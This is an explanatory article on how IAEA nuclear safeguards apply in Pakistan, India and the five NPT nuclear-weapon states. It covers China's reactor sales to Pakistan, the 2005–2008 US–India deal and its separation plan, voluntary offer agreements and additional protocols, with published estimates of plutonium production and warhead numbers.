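Pakistan's weapons programme began with uranium. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for enrichment centrifuges from the Netherlands, where he had worked for a contractor to the enrichment company Urenco. Pakistan used the designs to build a plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, that has never been under safeguards.

Pakistan also wanted plutonium, and ordered a reprocessing plant from France, to be built at Chashma. In 1976 the two countries signed a safeguards agreement for the plant with the IAEA, but France backed out two years later under American pressure. Pakistan later separated plutonium at its own smaller plant near Rawalpindi, and satellite images suggest that it eventually finished the Chashma plant too. Inspectors have access to neither plant. France's withdrawal delayed the programme, but it also ended the deal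 that would have brought inspectors in.

The plutonium comes from Khushab, in Punjab, where Pakistan has built four heavy-water reactors without foreign safeguards conditions. The first started up in 1998. Outside analysts usually estimate each reactor's power at 40 to 50 megawatts. If all four ran at full power for 250 days a year, they would make about 36 to 45 kg of plutonium annually, enough for around five bombs by the IAEA's measure.

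### China's reactor sales

Pakistan does not meet the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 requirement for comprehensive safeguards, but China was free to sell it reactors until it joined the group in 2004.

China had signed the contract for Chashma 2 just before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and it told the other members about the deal. The group's exception for existing contracts therefore covered that sale, which caused little trouble. The argument started in 2010, when it became clear that China would also supply Chashma 3 and 4. China maintained that its pre-2004 cooperation agreements with Pakistan covered these reactors. American officials objected that China had not mentioned any further reactors when it joined and would need the group's permission to sell them. Eco-Business' *IAEA nod to China, Pak pact for two new nuclear reactors* also reported that the sale would require the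 group's approval.

China's claim is weak for Chashma 3 and 4 and weaker for later reactors, most clearly Chashma 5. A general promise to cooperate is not a contract for a particular reactor, and if it counted as one, China could keep selling reactors to Pakistan indefinitely. China and Pakistan signed the cooperation agreement for Chashma 5 in 2017, and it will use the Hualong One design, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Chinese companies developed that design after China had joined the group.

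China and Pakistan have a better argument in the exemption that the group gave India in 2008, which Pakistan cites as a precedent. But that is an argument for giving Pakistan an exemption, which the group has not done. The group can do little about the sales, because its guidelines are not legally binding and it decides by consensus, which gives China a veto.

The IAEA's board decides whether to approve the inspection arrangements for a sale, but the agency does not decide whether the sale complies with the group's rules. Refusing to approve the inspections would hardly help to prevent diversion. The board unanimously approved the agreement for Chashma 3 and 4 while India was a member. It also unanimously approved the one for Chashma 5 on 4 March 2026, according to Dawn's *IAEA’s board of governors unanimously approves safeguards for Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026). Builders had poured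 that reactor's first concrete in December 2024. It will produce 1,200 megawatts of electricity, more than any other reactor in Pakistan, and should start up by 2030. It will cost about $4.8 billion, mostly financed by Chinese loans.

### Do these inspections achieve anything?

Critics sometimes say that inspections in countries with uninspected weapons programmes are only for show, because the government already has the bomb and makes its weapons material elsewhere. This is nearly true of Israel, where the inspections at Soreq protect a small stock of American highly enriched uranium and have no effect on Dimona.

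Pakistan's six working power reactors, which are inspected, make far more plutonium than its uninspected reactors at Khushab. They have a combined capacity of 3,530 megawatts and run more than 90 per cent of the time. Reactors of this type typically make 200 to 250 kg of plutonium for every 1,000 megawatts of electricity supplied over a year, so Pakistan's must make between 640 and 800 kg a year, at least fourteen times the estimate for Khushab. This plutonium is still inside spent fuel, and its mix of isotopes is less convenient for weapons than Khushab's. If Pakistan separated it, each year's output could still supply 80 to 100 bombs by the IAEA's measure, but inspectors would have a good chance of noticing if the fuel went missing.

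Pakistan's choices suggest that the restriction matters. Its safeguarded Karachi 1 reactor was making plutonium from the early 1970s, more than 25 years before the first reactor at Khushab started up. If Pakistan had expected to divert fuel from Karachi without consequences, it would have had less need to work for years on building other reactors. This is not proof, since Pakistan also lacked a large reprocessing plant and had put most of its effort into enriched uranium.

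A more serious objection is that imports help the weapons programme indirectly. Fuel from China probably frees little Pakistani uranium for bombs, because Pakistan mines roughly 45 tonnes of uranium a year and power reactors of this capacity need more than 500. Without imports Pakistan could not run these reactors, so it would not have to choose between weapons and electricity on this scale. Trained engineers are harder to account for, because no agreement can keep what they learn at Chashma from being useful at Khushab.

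The inspections cannot limit the number of weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that at the start of 2025 Pakistan had about 170 warheads and Israel about 90. Either country could double its arsenal using uninspected plants without breaking its safeguards agreements.

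## India: a negotiated split between civilian and military plants

Most of India's inspected reactors came under safeguards through a single deal with the United States, negotiated between 2005 and 2008, whereas Pakistan's came under them one purchase at a time. India divided its nuclear plants into civilian and military and opened the civilian plants to IAEA inspectors. In return, it regained access to foreign uranium and reactors, which it had largely lost after testing a nuclear device in 1974.

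### The 1974 test

The plutonium for that test came from CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor near Bombay. Canada agreed to supply the reactor in 1956 and the United States supplied its heavy water. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier insisted on inspections, and the IAEA did not yet exist.

CIRUS reached full power in 1963. According to *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006), India separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel at a plant in nearby Trombay, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a device containing about 6 kg. India maintained that the explosion was "peaceful" and so kept its promise. Canada disagreed and ended nuclear cooperation. A handful of exporting countries began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

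India also lost fuel for its power stations. The United States stopped supplying the two American reactors at Tarapur after tightening its export law in 1978, even though they were under safeguards. India had to turn to France, and later to Russia and China. By 1998, when it tested five more nuclear devices, India was building most of its own reactors and running them on domestic uranium. The ore was very poor, with at most about half a kilogram of uranium per tonne of rock.

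### The 2005 statement and the separation plan

On 18 July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced the outline of a deal in which India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards and sign an additional protocol. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bush would ask Congress to change American law and ask other nuclear exporters to make an exception for India.

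India itself decided which plants to classify as civilian and which as military. Its weapons programme had grown out of its research on nuclear power, so the two shared sites, staff and materials. The plan that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2006) published in March 2006 took account of each plant's location and the military significance of its materials, and called the choice "solely an Indian determination". In May, Singh presented Parliament with the final version, *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (Government of India, 2006), which named the reactors and gave dates. It covered 22 power reactors, seven of them still under construction.

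| Reactors | Number | Treatment under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Tarapur 1–2, Rajasthan 1–2, Kudankulam 1–2 | 6 | Inspected because foreign suppliers required it |
| Rajasthan 3–6, Kakrapar 1–2, Narora 1–2 | 8 | Newly offered for inspection, in stages up to 2014 |
| Tarapur 3–4, Madras 1–2, Kaiga 1–4 | 8 | Outside inspection |

The often-quoted figure of 14 out of 22 reactors overstates what India gave up. Six of the 14 had to accept inspectors anyway, so the new concession was eight fairly small reactors. India also promised to close CIRUS, which it did in 2010, and to list as civilian several plants that make reactor fuel.

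### The 2008 waiver

India still needed a waiver from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule on comprehensive safeguards, and any member could block it. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and other members wanted tougher conditions, including an end to trade if India tested again. After two rounds of talks in Vienna, the group agreed to the waiver on 6 September 2008.

The waiver lets members sell nuclear goods for use in India's inspected civilian plants. It refers to India's earlier promises, including a voluntary halt to testing. If India breaks them, any member can call for consultations, but trade does not automatically end. American law is stricter and would in most circumstances stop US nuclear exports after a test. In 2011 the group tightened its rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, which it now reserves for members of the NPT, so India remains excluded from that trade.

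### How India adds plants to the list

The IAEA's board had approved India's safeguards agreement five weeks before the waiver. The *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (INFCIRC/754, 2009) entered into force on 11 May 2009. Most of it repeats the 1968 rules for item-specific agreements, including the 1 kg exemption for plutonium, but its list of plants is unusual.

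The list of safeguarded plants was blank when India signed the agreement. Under paragraph 14, India adds a plant "on the basis of its sole determination", and safeguards apply from the day the IAEA receives India's letter. The IAEA cannot add a plant itself. Paragraph 13 also let India wait to start until it judged that conditions were right, so in practice it could first make sure that foreign fuel was available.

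The agreement also lets India bring plants covered by older agreements under the new one, and suspend the older agreements if the other parties agree. This addresses Buechler's complaint about overlapping lists, but not the one about the lack of procedures for enrichment plants. India and the IAEA would have to agree on those procedures before India could list an enrichment plant.

### How a plant can leave the list

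India can add a plant by letter, but it needs the IAEA's agreement to remove one. Under paragraph 32, safeguards on a listed plant end only after India and the IAEA "have jointly determined" that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity, which rules out a working reactor. The agreement has no clause allowing India to withdraw, and it lasts until safeguards have ended on everything it covers or both sides agree to end it.

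India's doubts about permanence appear in the preamble, where it notes that "an essential basis" of its consent is reliable access to foreign fuel, including help building a reserve. India adds that it "may take corrective measures to ensure uninterrupted operation of its civilian nuclear reactors" if foreign supplies stop. The agreement does not define those measures.

On one reading, India's corrective measures include taking reactors out of safeguards. The argument is that India accepted inspections in exchange for fuel, so it no longer owes them if the fuel stops. Varadarajan's interpretation of the IAEA's 1973 memorandum on duration supports this reading, and paragraph 29 of the safeguards agreement requires India and the IAEA to take that memorandum into account. The Indian government has kept the possibility open, maintaining in a 2018 reply to Parliament, *Nuclear Facilities Under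 IAEA Safeguards*, that the agreement has adequate provisions for termination.

The other reading is that India may take any measure to keep its reactors running, as long as they stay under inspection. It could draw on its reserve, buy fuel from another supplier or load its own uranium, and safeguards would then cover the plutonium made from that uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, told the board in August 2008 that safeguards could end only on the terms set out in the agreement.

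The second reading is much stronger. A preamble can help to interpret an unclear clause, but paragraph 32 is clear. Another clause covers breaches of supply deals that disrupt a listed plant, and it requires only that India report the disruption to the IAEA. The IAEA also never promised India any fuel, so a supplier's broken promise would be a weak excuse for India to break its agreement with the IAEA. India's past conduct also supports this reading. When the original safeguards agreement for Tarapur ran out in 1993, India agreed to keep the material there under inspection, and an IAEA list of its agreements records the new arrangement from 1994.

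Still, a government could use the phrase to put pressure on its suppliers by threatening to remove a reactor from safeguards, even if its legal right to do so was disputed. India has not made such a threat.

### The additional protocol of 2014

India's additional protocol entered into force in July 2014. Israel and Pakistan still have none, according to the IAEA's (2024) safeguards statement. But India's protocol contains little of the standard text.

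India's Additional Protocol mainly requires the country to report its exports of nuclear material and specialised equipment. It also makes inspectors' work easier, for instance with long-term visas and secure communications. It does not give them short-notice access to other buildings on a nuclear site, or the right to take environmental samples around the country to look for undeclared work. India also does not have to report on its uranium mines or fuel-cycle research.

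Those are the parts of the standard protocol that help inspectors find secret plants. They would have little purpose in India, where military plants are known to exist and the agreement allows them. Export reports can still help the IAEA notice if another country is buying parts for a secret programme.

### What India kept outside

The eight uninspected power reactors all use heavy water and natural uranium. Like Pakistan's Karachi 1, they can be refueled while running, which makes it easier to produce plutonium suitable for weapons. Their combined capacity is 2,400 megawatts.

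India also kept back the plants that matter most for making bombs:

- Dhruva, a 100-megawatt research reactor that makes weapon-grade plutonium.
- The enrichment plants, which mainly supply fuel for nuclear submarines. Wadhwa (2026), in a brief on advanced reactor fuel, notes that India's enrichment expertise is still on the uninspected side.
- Most reprocessing, except while a plant is handling safeguarded spent fuel.
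- The fast breeder reactors, including a large prototype at Kalpakkam, near Chennai.

The breeder was the most controversial exclusion. Anil Kakodkar, then head of India's Department of Atomic Energy, argued that inspections would hamper research. He also said the programme had to stay off the civilian list to maintain India's energy security and nuclear deterrent. Mian and colleagues replied that Germany and Japan had developed breeders under safeguards.

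The deal also did not cover plutonium in spent fuel that reactors had discharged before India listed them for inspection. By May 2006, the uninspected power reactors had made about 11.5 tonnes of plutonium, and Mian and colleagues calculated that six reactors due for listing would add another 4.3 tonnes before India listed them.

### The position in 2026

India completed the promised list on time, adding the last two reactors, at Narora, in December 2014. It has since listed facilities beyond those it promised. Rajasthan 7 and 8 had been under construction for about eight years when India listed them in December 2019. In 2024 the Department of Atomic Energy reported that India had recently added Kudankulam 5 and 6, which brought the total to 31 facilities, 22 of them power reactors built or under construction.

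India had 24 operating power reactors in 2026, with a total capacity of 8,780 megawatts, according to Eastern Mirror's *Nine nuclear reactors under construction as India advances to 100 GW capacity*. Sixteen are on the safeguards list. They account for about 73 per cent of the total capacity, based on reactor capacities in a government list from the Press Information Bureau. The share is rising because most of the capacity under construction is also on the safeguards list.

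The newest is Rajasthan 8, a 700-megawatt reactor that started its first chain reaction on 30 November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian plant* (2026). India is not about to retire its uninspected reactors, however. Kaiga 1, one of them, had restarted a few days earlier after a long refurbishment, according to World Nuclear News' *Start-up milestones for Indian plants* (2026).

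The prototype breeder has also started up, about 16 years late. *While the World Watched Iran, India Quietly Made a Nuclear Breakthrough* (Pereira, 2026), published on 10 April, reports that it had achieved a chain reaction. The reactor remains outside safeguards. India has approved early work on two more breeders of the same size and will decide for itself whether to classify them as civilian.

The SHANTI Act of 2025 replaced India's 1962 atomic energy law and opened nuclear power to private companies. It also replaced a 2010 liability law that had discouraged foreign suppliers by exposing them to claims after an accident. The government keeps control of enrichment and reprocessing. More private and foreign reactors would probably mean more inspected ones, since any reactor that uses imported equipment or fuel must be listed for inspection. But the Act does not require the government to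 list a reactor that uses neither.

### Why the IAEA's table shows eleven reactors

The IAEA's table for 2024 shows 11 power reactors under safeguards in India, fewer than the 14 in the 2006 plan and half the number that India has listed. The figure was already 11 at the end of 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a website that reproduces the IAEA's count.

The IAEA's own copy of the list from August 2020 includes all 14 reactors, with the date each came under safeguards, so India did not keep three back. The most likely explanation for the lower figure in the table is that it counts facilities, and that a facility in India can be a station with two reactors. India builds most of its reactors in pairs, and 22 reactors make exactly eleven pairs. The IAEA has not confirmed this explanation, and it seems to count Pakistan's reactors one by one, but no other fits as well.

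### Does imported uranium help India to make bombs?

The best-known objection to the deal was that imported uranium could free India's own uranium for weapons. India can use the imports only in inspected reactors, but they can replace domestic uranium there. In December 2005, K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, recommended that India classify as many power reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported uranium and save domestic uranium for weapon-grade plutonium.

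Mian and colleagues worked out how much difference it could make. In 2006 India's reactors and enrichment plants needed about 475 tonnes of domestic uranium a year, but its mines produced less than 300. India was covering the shortfall from old stocks, which the researchers expected to run out in 2007. For the years after 2014, when all the promised reactors would be under safeguards, they assumed that a new mine at Nalgonda would raise annual output to between 450 and 500 tonnes.

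The table sets out their figures, with the sums completed for a future without imports.

| Domestic uranium, tonnes a year | With imports | Without imports |
|---|---|---|
| Eight uninspected power reactors | 338 | 338 |
| Dhruva | 29 | 29 |
| Enrichment | 10 | 10 |
| Inspected heavy-water reactors | 0 | 300 |
| Total needed | 377 | 677 |
| Output of mines | 450–500 | 450–500 |
| Balance | 73 to 123 spare | 177 to 227 short |

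Uranium imports meant that India did not have to choose between electricity and weapons, because it could run every reactor and still have around 100 tonnes of uranium a year to spare.

India could use the spare uranium in one of its uninspected power reactors. A 220-megawatt reactor produces about 760 megawatts of heat, or about 222,000 megawatt-days a year if it runs 80 per cent of the time. Each tonne of fuel normally supplies 7,000 megawatt-days, so the reactor needs about 32 tonnes a year. Fuel left in that long builds up plutonium-240, which can set off a bomb too early. To get weapon-grade plutonium, operators would remove the fuel after only 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne. The reactor would then use 222 tonnes of fuel a year and, at 0.9 kg of plutonium per tonne, make about 200 kg of plutonium annually.

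That is enough for 25 bombs a year by the IAEA's measure, or 40 at the paper's figure of 5 kg per warhead. The extra 190 tonnes of uranium needed is more than India's expected surplus. But according to the paper, India could save about 60 tonnes by using some recycled uranium in the other seven reactors. That would reduce the extra uranium needed to 130 tonnes, just above the top of the range expected for the surplus.

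### The breeder's plutonium

The prototype breeder could produce almost as much. In *Weapon-Grade Plutonium Production Potential in the Indian Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor*, Glaser and Ramana (2007) modelled the reactor in three dimensions and estimated that it could make up to 140 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for 17 bombs.

The reactor's core runs on plutonium from the spent fuel of ordinary power reactors, which contains a lot of plutonium-240. A blanket of uranium around the core captures stray neutrons and turns into much purer plutonium. If India reprocesses the blanket separately, it can use plutonium poorly suited to weapons as fuel to produce plutonium that is ideal for them.

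India could fuel the breeder from spent fuel it already held outside inspection, so it could have done the same without the deal, and imported uranium has little to do with it. The dispute over the breeder is about where India drew the line between civilian and military plants. If India had listed the reactor as civilian, inspectors would be tracking its plutonium.

### The replies

In the 2006 report *Atoms for War?*, Ashley Tellis, an American analyst who had advised his government on the deal, answered the uranium argument. He argued that India had plenty of uranium in the ground, and that its shortage came from slow investment in mines and mills, which it could fix without outside help.

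The Carnegie Endowment (2006), which published the report, described a case in which India used a quarter of the core of each of its eight uninspected reactors to make weapons material for the rest of the reactors' lives. Those reactors and India's two plutonium-producing research reactors would need between 20,903 and 30,212 tonnes of uranium in total. Mian and colleagues themselves put India's reserves at about 96,500 tonnes. India could therefore have built a far larger arsenal without importing uranium, if it had been willing to pay for the mines.

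Tellis is right about the long run, but the critics were concerned with the supply in each year, and on that they have the better case. India was short of uranium in 2006 and could not quickly mine more, because local opposition slowed the opening of new mines. Imports relieved the shortage, so India did not have to cut either electricity or weapons production.

Uranium supply probably did not limit India's arsenal. The uninspected spent fuel held 11.5 tonnes of plutonium, enough for more than 1,400 bombs by the IAEA's measure. This plutonium was not weapon-grade, but bomb designers can use it, and Mian and colleagues cite reports that India used such material in one of its 1998 tests. If India had wanted hundreds more warheads quickly, it could have started with this plutonium.

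### What India has done since

The deal's critics feared that India would sharply increase its production of weapons material. In a July 2006 draft, Mian and colleagues warned that India could go from making enough for about seven weapons a year to enough for 40 or 50.

There is no sign that this has happened. They estimated that India had about 500 kg of weapon-grade plutonium in 2006. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of analysts, estimated the stock in the early 2020s at about 700 kg, give or take 150 kg. One power reactor used to make plutonium for weapons could have produced that increase in a year.

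These estimates could miss plutonium from the eight power reactors, because analysts base them largely on how often Dhruva and CIRUS seem to have run. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) concluded that most of the plutonium in India's weapons came from its small dedicated reactors and a smaller amount from power reactors, but nobody outside India can check this.

Electricity output provides some independent evidence of whether a power reactor is making weapon-grade plutonium. A reactor doing so would have to change its fuel about seven times as fast, which would keep the refuelling machine busy for most of the day. Mian and colleagues expected its output to fall to between 60 and 80 per cent. Kaiga 1 ran at close to full power for 962 days without a break between 2016 and 2018. This makes it unlikely that Kaiga 1 was producing plutonium for weapons then, but it doesn't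 show what the other seven reactors were doing.

India's arsenal has still grown, from the usual estimate of 40 to 50 warheads in 2006 to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate of about 180 at the start of 2025. India could have made most of the added warheads from plutonium it already had in 2006. That may change now that the breeder is running, because it could in principle make more weapon-grade plutonium in two years than India seems to have added in the previous sixteen.

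### Did the deal reward India for staying outside the NPT?

The deal gave India most of the nuclear trade open to members of the NPT, while letting it keep its weapons. George Perkovich, an American expert on India's nuclear programme, objected to this early on in *Faulty Promises* (2005). He saw that Washington wanted the world to accept India as a responsible nuclear power even though it would not join the treaty.

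Robert Einhorn, a former US official then at CSIS, a Washington research institute, was blunter in testimony the following year, saying the deal gave India "virtually all that they wanted", including complete freedom to make more material for weapons. The United States got little more than the hope of a closer partnership. That hope seems to have mattered more to the Bush administration than inspections did. An American official quoted by the Arms Control Association said an earlier accord with India was meant "to help India become a major world power in the 21st century".

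Supporters, including ElBaradei, replied that thirty years of restrictions had not brought India into the treaty or stopped it from making bombs. Under the old policy, inspectors could see only four of India's operating power reactors, and they now have permanent access to sixteen. Mian and colleagues, who were among the critics, calculated that the plan would also cut the yearly production of uninspected plutonium from about 2,000 kg in 2007 to 1,250 kg after 2014.

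The deal widened inspection but did little for arms control. Even 1,250 kg a year is far more plutonium than India has ever used in weapons, so a smaller uninspected supply hardly limits its arsenal. The harm to the NPT is harder to measure. No member has left to seek a similar deal. But Pakistan asked for one in 2006 and the United States refused. Pakistan's military leadership cited India's uninspected reactors as a reason to make sure of its own deterrent. India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, and China has blocked it, arguing that members should belong to the NPT.

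Halting production of weapons material would have done much more than inspecting eight more reactors. By 2006, the United States, Russia, Britain and France had each announced a halt, and China had informally indicated that it had stopped too. India promised only to support talks on a treaty to ban such production worldwide, and those talks have still not produced a draft.

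## Voluntary offers: how nuclear-weapon states list, open and withdraw facilities

The five nuclear-weapon states only have to notify the IAEA to take a facility off their safeguards lists, whereas India needs the agency's agreement to remove a working reactor. If they give notice, they can even move plutonium from an inspected store to a bomb factory, and inspectors will have no grounds for complaint. No treaty obliges these states to accept inspections. They do so because of a promise the United States and Britain made in 1967, when they wanted other industrial countries to join the NPT.

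### The offers of December 1967

During the NPT negotiations, Japan and the European Community countries without nuclear weapons objected to a rule that would send inspectors to their plants but not to American and British ones. They expected to compete with those two countries for sales of reactors and fuel. In *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988), the IAEA adviser von Baeckmann wrote that they worried about the cost of inspections and that foreign inspectors might learn trade secrets or the terms of confidential contracts.

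By late 1967 this dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty. On 2 December, in a speech marking the 25th anniversary of the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, President Lyndon Johnson said that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Once safeguards under the treaty began, he said, the United States would allow the IAEA to inspect all its nuclear activities except those "with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later.

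The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation published a history of the offer with the text of the later agreement, in *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. The department credits the two offers with helping to win over key industrial countries, and notes that West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the offers' importance. It had an obvious interest in telling the story this way, but von Baeckmann also cites a declaration that West Germany made when it signed the NPT.

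### Why the IAEA inspects only a sample

The IAEA could not afford to take up the offers in full. The nearly 50 governments that met in 1970 and 1971 to draft the rules for NPT safeguards realised that the United States and Britain had as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear-weapon states combined. Inspecting all the eligible American and British plants would have doubled the safeguards budget to monitor two countries that already had nuclear weapons.

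Australia proposed a cheaper way to keep the promise, and Italy, Japan and West Germany supported it. The IAEA would fully inspect only plants with advanced designs and plants in fields where international competition was strong. Companies running these plants had the most to lose if they were inspected and their foreign rivals were not. Von Baeckmann recalled a suggestion that the agency spend between a fifth and a third of the effort that full coverage would need, but its actual effort never reached even that level.

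Australia and several other countries also wanted every eligible plant to share the burden of safeguards, at least by sending the IAEA its design information and accounts. The IAEA feared that so many reports would overwhelm its staff. The American agreement therefore lets the agency choose some plants that must report but are not routinely inspected.

### Listing, selection and withdrawal

The American agreement, which took effect in December 1980, shows how the procedure works. The government first lists the "eligible facilities", those that it considers to have no direct national security significance. The IAEA has no say in this list, but it chooses which of the facilities to inspect. The government cannot veto the choice of these "selected facilities", although the IAEA must take account of the government's duty to treat similar American companies alike.

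A selected facility gives the IAEA its design information, keeps accounts of its nuclear material and admits inspectors, who follow the same procedures they would use at a similar plant in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The first American list had more than 200 facilities. In early 1981 the IAEA selected two power reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel for inspection. Until 1988 it replaced them about every two years, so that no company had inspectors permanently while its competitors had none. By the end of 1984 every commercial American plant making fuel for power reactors had come under inspection or the reporting rules.

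The United States can take things out in two ways:

- It can withdraw nuclear material from a selected facility by notifying the IAEA in advance. Safeguards on the material end when it leaves.
- It can remove a whole facility from the list. For a selected facility, it must give the IAEA the date of removal and the quantity and composition of the material inside. "In exceptional circumstances" it can do this without advance notice.

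The agreement sets no minimum notice period for either. The country also remains a member of the NPT, because withdrawal from safeguards is separate from leaving the treaty.

A state can remove a facility from its list for reasons unrelated to weapons. In July 1983 the United States listed a gas centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, and the IAEA selected it the following month. For two years inspectors could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the halls that held the centrifuges. The Department of Energy then cancelled the project, removed the nuclear material and took the plant off the list.

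One clause does restrict withdrawals. The new agreement suspended older ones under which the United States had already accepted safeguards on some material, so the material under safeguards must always be at least equivalent, in quantity and composition, to what the older agreements would have covered. In August 1981, for example, the IAEA selected a closed research reactor where the government stored plutonium. Safeguarding that plutonium satisfied an earlier American commitment to keep two kilograms under safeguards, so the government could withdraw it only if an equivalent amount remained under inspection elsewhere.

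### Why inspectors look for undeclared withdrawal

In a non-nuclear-weapon state, inspectors try to detect diversion. That aim would make little sense in the United States, which may legally make nuclear weapons and whose safeguards agreement does not limit how it uses its nuclear material. The aim in Article 28 of that agreement is therefore "timely detection of withdrawal, other than in accordance with the terms of this Agreement". In practice, inspectors check that nobody has removed material without notifying the IAEA.

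Suppose a nuclear-weapon state keeps 1,000 kg of plutonium in a selected store, and no older commitments apply to it. The government tells the IAEA that it will withdraw 200 kg, enough for 25 bombs, then sends that plutonium to a weapons plant. If inspectors find the remaining 800 kg at their next visit, the state has kept to its agreement. If they find only 790 kg, and measurement error cannot explain the gap, the state has broken the agreement, even if the missing 10 kg went to an unlisted civilian laboratory.

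Governments have little reason to break this rule. A country that wants its plutonium back can announce that it is taking it, so deceiving inspectors would only hide the timing and amount.

If the United States broke the rule, the IAEA's board could ask it to remedy the breach and, if it failed to, report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and the other four nuclear-weapon states each have a veto.

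### The five agreements compared

The offers vary widely in scope.

| State | IAEA document | In force since | What the state offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | INFCIRC/263, since replaced | 1978 | All civilian material and facilities, with exclusions for national security |
| United States | INFCIRC/288 | 1980 | All facilities except those with direct national security significance |
| France | INFCIRC/290 | 1981 | Material that France designates |
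| Soviet Union, now Russia | INFCIRC/327 | 1985 | Some peaceful facilities, which the government designates |
| China | INFCIRC/369 | 1989 | Some civilian facilities, which the government designates |

Britain and the United States offered all their facilities for safeguards, with exceptions, while China, France and Russia offered only the facilities they chose to name. A new civilian power reactor in the United States therefore falls within the American offer unless the government excludes it for national security reasons, whereas Russia can build one and never offer it.

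The Soviet agreement is more guarded than the American, British and French ones. In the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985), the Soviet government calls its offer "an act of good will" covering several power stations and research reactors. To withdraw material, the government must notify the IAEA, but the rule omits the words "in advance" found in the American version. The omission may not matter much, since the rule applies when the government "intends" to withdraw material.

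The agreements differ more clearly in how they handle disputes. Either the United States or the IAEA can usually take an unresolved dispute to binding arbitration. The Soviet agreement allows arbitration only if both sides consent. It also does not use the word "non-compliance", but the board can act if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that material has stayed in place.

China's agreement has been in force since 18 September 1989, according to the IAEA's list of the country's treaties. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the original offer as covering China's "civilian nuclear facilities", but the offer China announced in 1985 covered only some of them. China and France both joined the NPT in 1992, after their agreements had taken effect.

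Von Baeckmann noted that the British and French agreements gave the IAEA both a right and an obligation to ensure that safeguards were applied, while the American and Soviet ones gave it only a right. The IAEA could therefore stop all inspections in the United States or Russia without breaching its agreement with either country.

Britain and France made their agreements jointly with Euratom, the European nuclear body, which has its own inspectors. The British agreement entered into force on 14 August 1978, according to the European Commission's *Draft Council Decision approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979). Euratom still inspects all civilian nuclear material in France, including at plants the IAEA has not selected. No equivalent body inspects American, Russian or Chinese plants.

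Britain lost Euratom's inspectors when it left the European Union, and its nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), took over the domestic inspections. Britain had signed a new agreement with the IAEA alone in 2018, which took effect at the end of 2020. Under this agreement, every facility that Britain offers must supply accounting reports and basic design information, even if the IAEA has not selected it, according to ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*. This is close to what Australia wanted in 1971. Britain can still remove facilities or withdraw material for national security reasons.

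### The additional protocols

All five states also have additional protocols in force, the IAEA reported in 2024. The five differ even more than the main agreements.

The American protocol includes the whole standard text, with short-notice access, so it looks the most generous, but it adds a right to refuse whenever information or access would involve activities of direct national security significance. The United States alone decides when to use this right. Its government told the Senate in 2002 that it would keep some nuclear material and activities undeclared, including some at civilian sites, and that the IAEA knew and accepted this. The protocol took effect in 2009.

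Under their additional protocols, France and Britain mainly give the IAEA information and access that could help it check on non-nuclear-weapon states. Van Moyland (1998), in *Progress on Protocols*, compared the two protocols with the standard text soon after the IAEA's board approved them. Both omit the right to go anywhere on a nuclear site, because military and civilian buildings may stand side by side. France and Britain can also exclude research and manufacturing that serve only their domestic industry.

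In some places these two countries promised more than the standard text requires. Both report on research they do with non-nuclear-weapon states, whether or not it involves nuclear material. France also agreed to report trade in flasks for moving spent fuel and in hot cells, the shielded rooms where technicians handle highly radioactive material by remote control. The standard export list omits both items.

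China's protocol took effect in 2002 and Russia's in 2007. Both provide for supplying information but give inspectors no extra access. India's 2014 protocol is similar.

The American protocol could give inspectors the most access, but van Moyland pointed out that its broad exception makes it hard to know how much they would get in practice. The British and French protocols are narrower, but the IAEA can more easily tell what it is entitled to. Like India's protocol, all five mainly help the IAEA trace nuclear trade and research involving countries without nuclear weapons, rather than find secret weapons plants.

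### How much the IAEA inspects

According to von Baeckmann, inspectors worked at nine facilities in four nuclear-weapon states in 1986. China did not yet have an agreement. The table lists these nine facilities alongside the ten selected in 2024.

| State | 1986 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fuel plant, two power reactors | One store |
| United Kingdom | Enrichment plant, spent-fuel pond, plutonium store | Enrichment plant, two stores |
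| France | Spent-fuel pond at a reprocessing plant | Fuel plant, reprocessing plant, enrichment plant |
| Soviet Union or Russia | Power reactor, research reactor | One store |
| China | None | Power reactor, enrichment plant |

In 1986, inspections took about 900 man-days in nuclear-weapon states and about 7,400 in non-nuclear-weapon states, where a man-day is one inspector's work for one day. Nuclear-weapon states therefore received nearly 11 per cent of the total effort, an average of 100 man-days for each of the nine facilities inspected in them.

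The IAEA had selected some of these plants for their advanced designs. But von Baeckmann reported that most of the effort went to facilities chosen to fulfil other safeguards commitments, such as those in the older agreements, and only part to the advanced or commercially sensitive plants that Australia had in mind.

The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it carries out in each nuclear-weapon state, but some national authorities do. France had 17 facilities open to regular IAEA inspection in 2024. The agency had selected three of them, at La Hague, Marcoule and the Georges Besse enrichment plant, and its inspectors made ten visits there, which took 61 man-days. Britain had 37 IAEA inspections in 2024, according to ONR's annual report. If those took as long on average as the French ones, the two countries together received under 300 man-days of inspection, even though they had six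 of the ten selected facilities.

These figures suggest a large drop since 1986, but inspectors now use cameras and other remote equipment for some checks that once required a visit.

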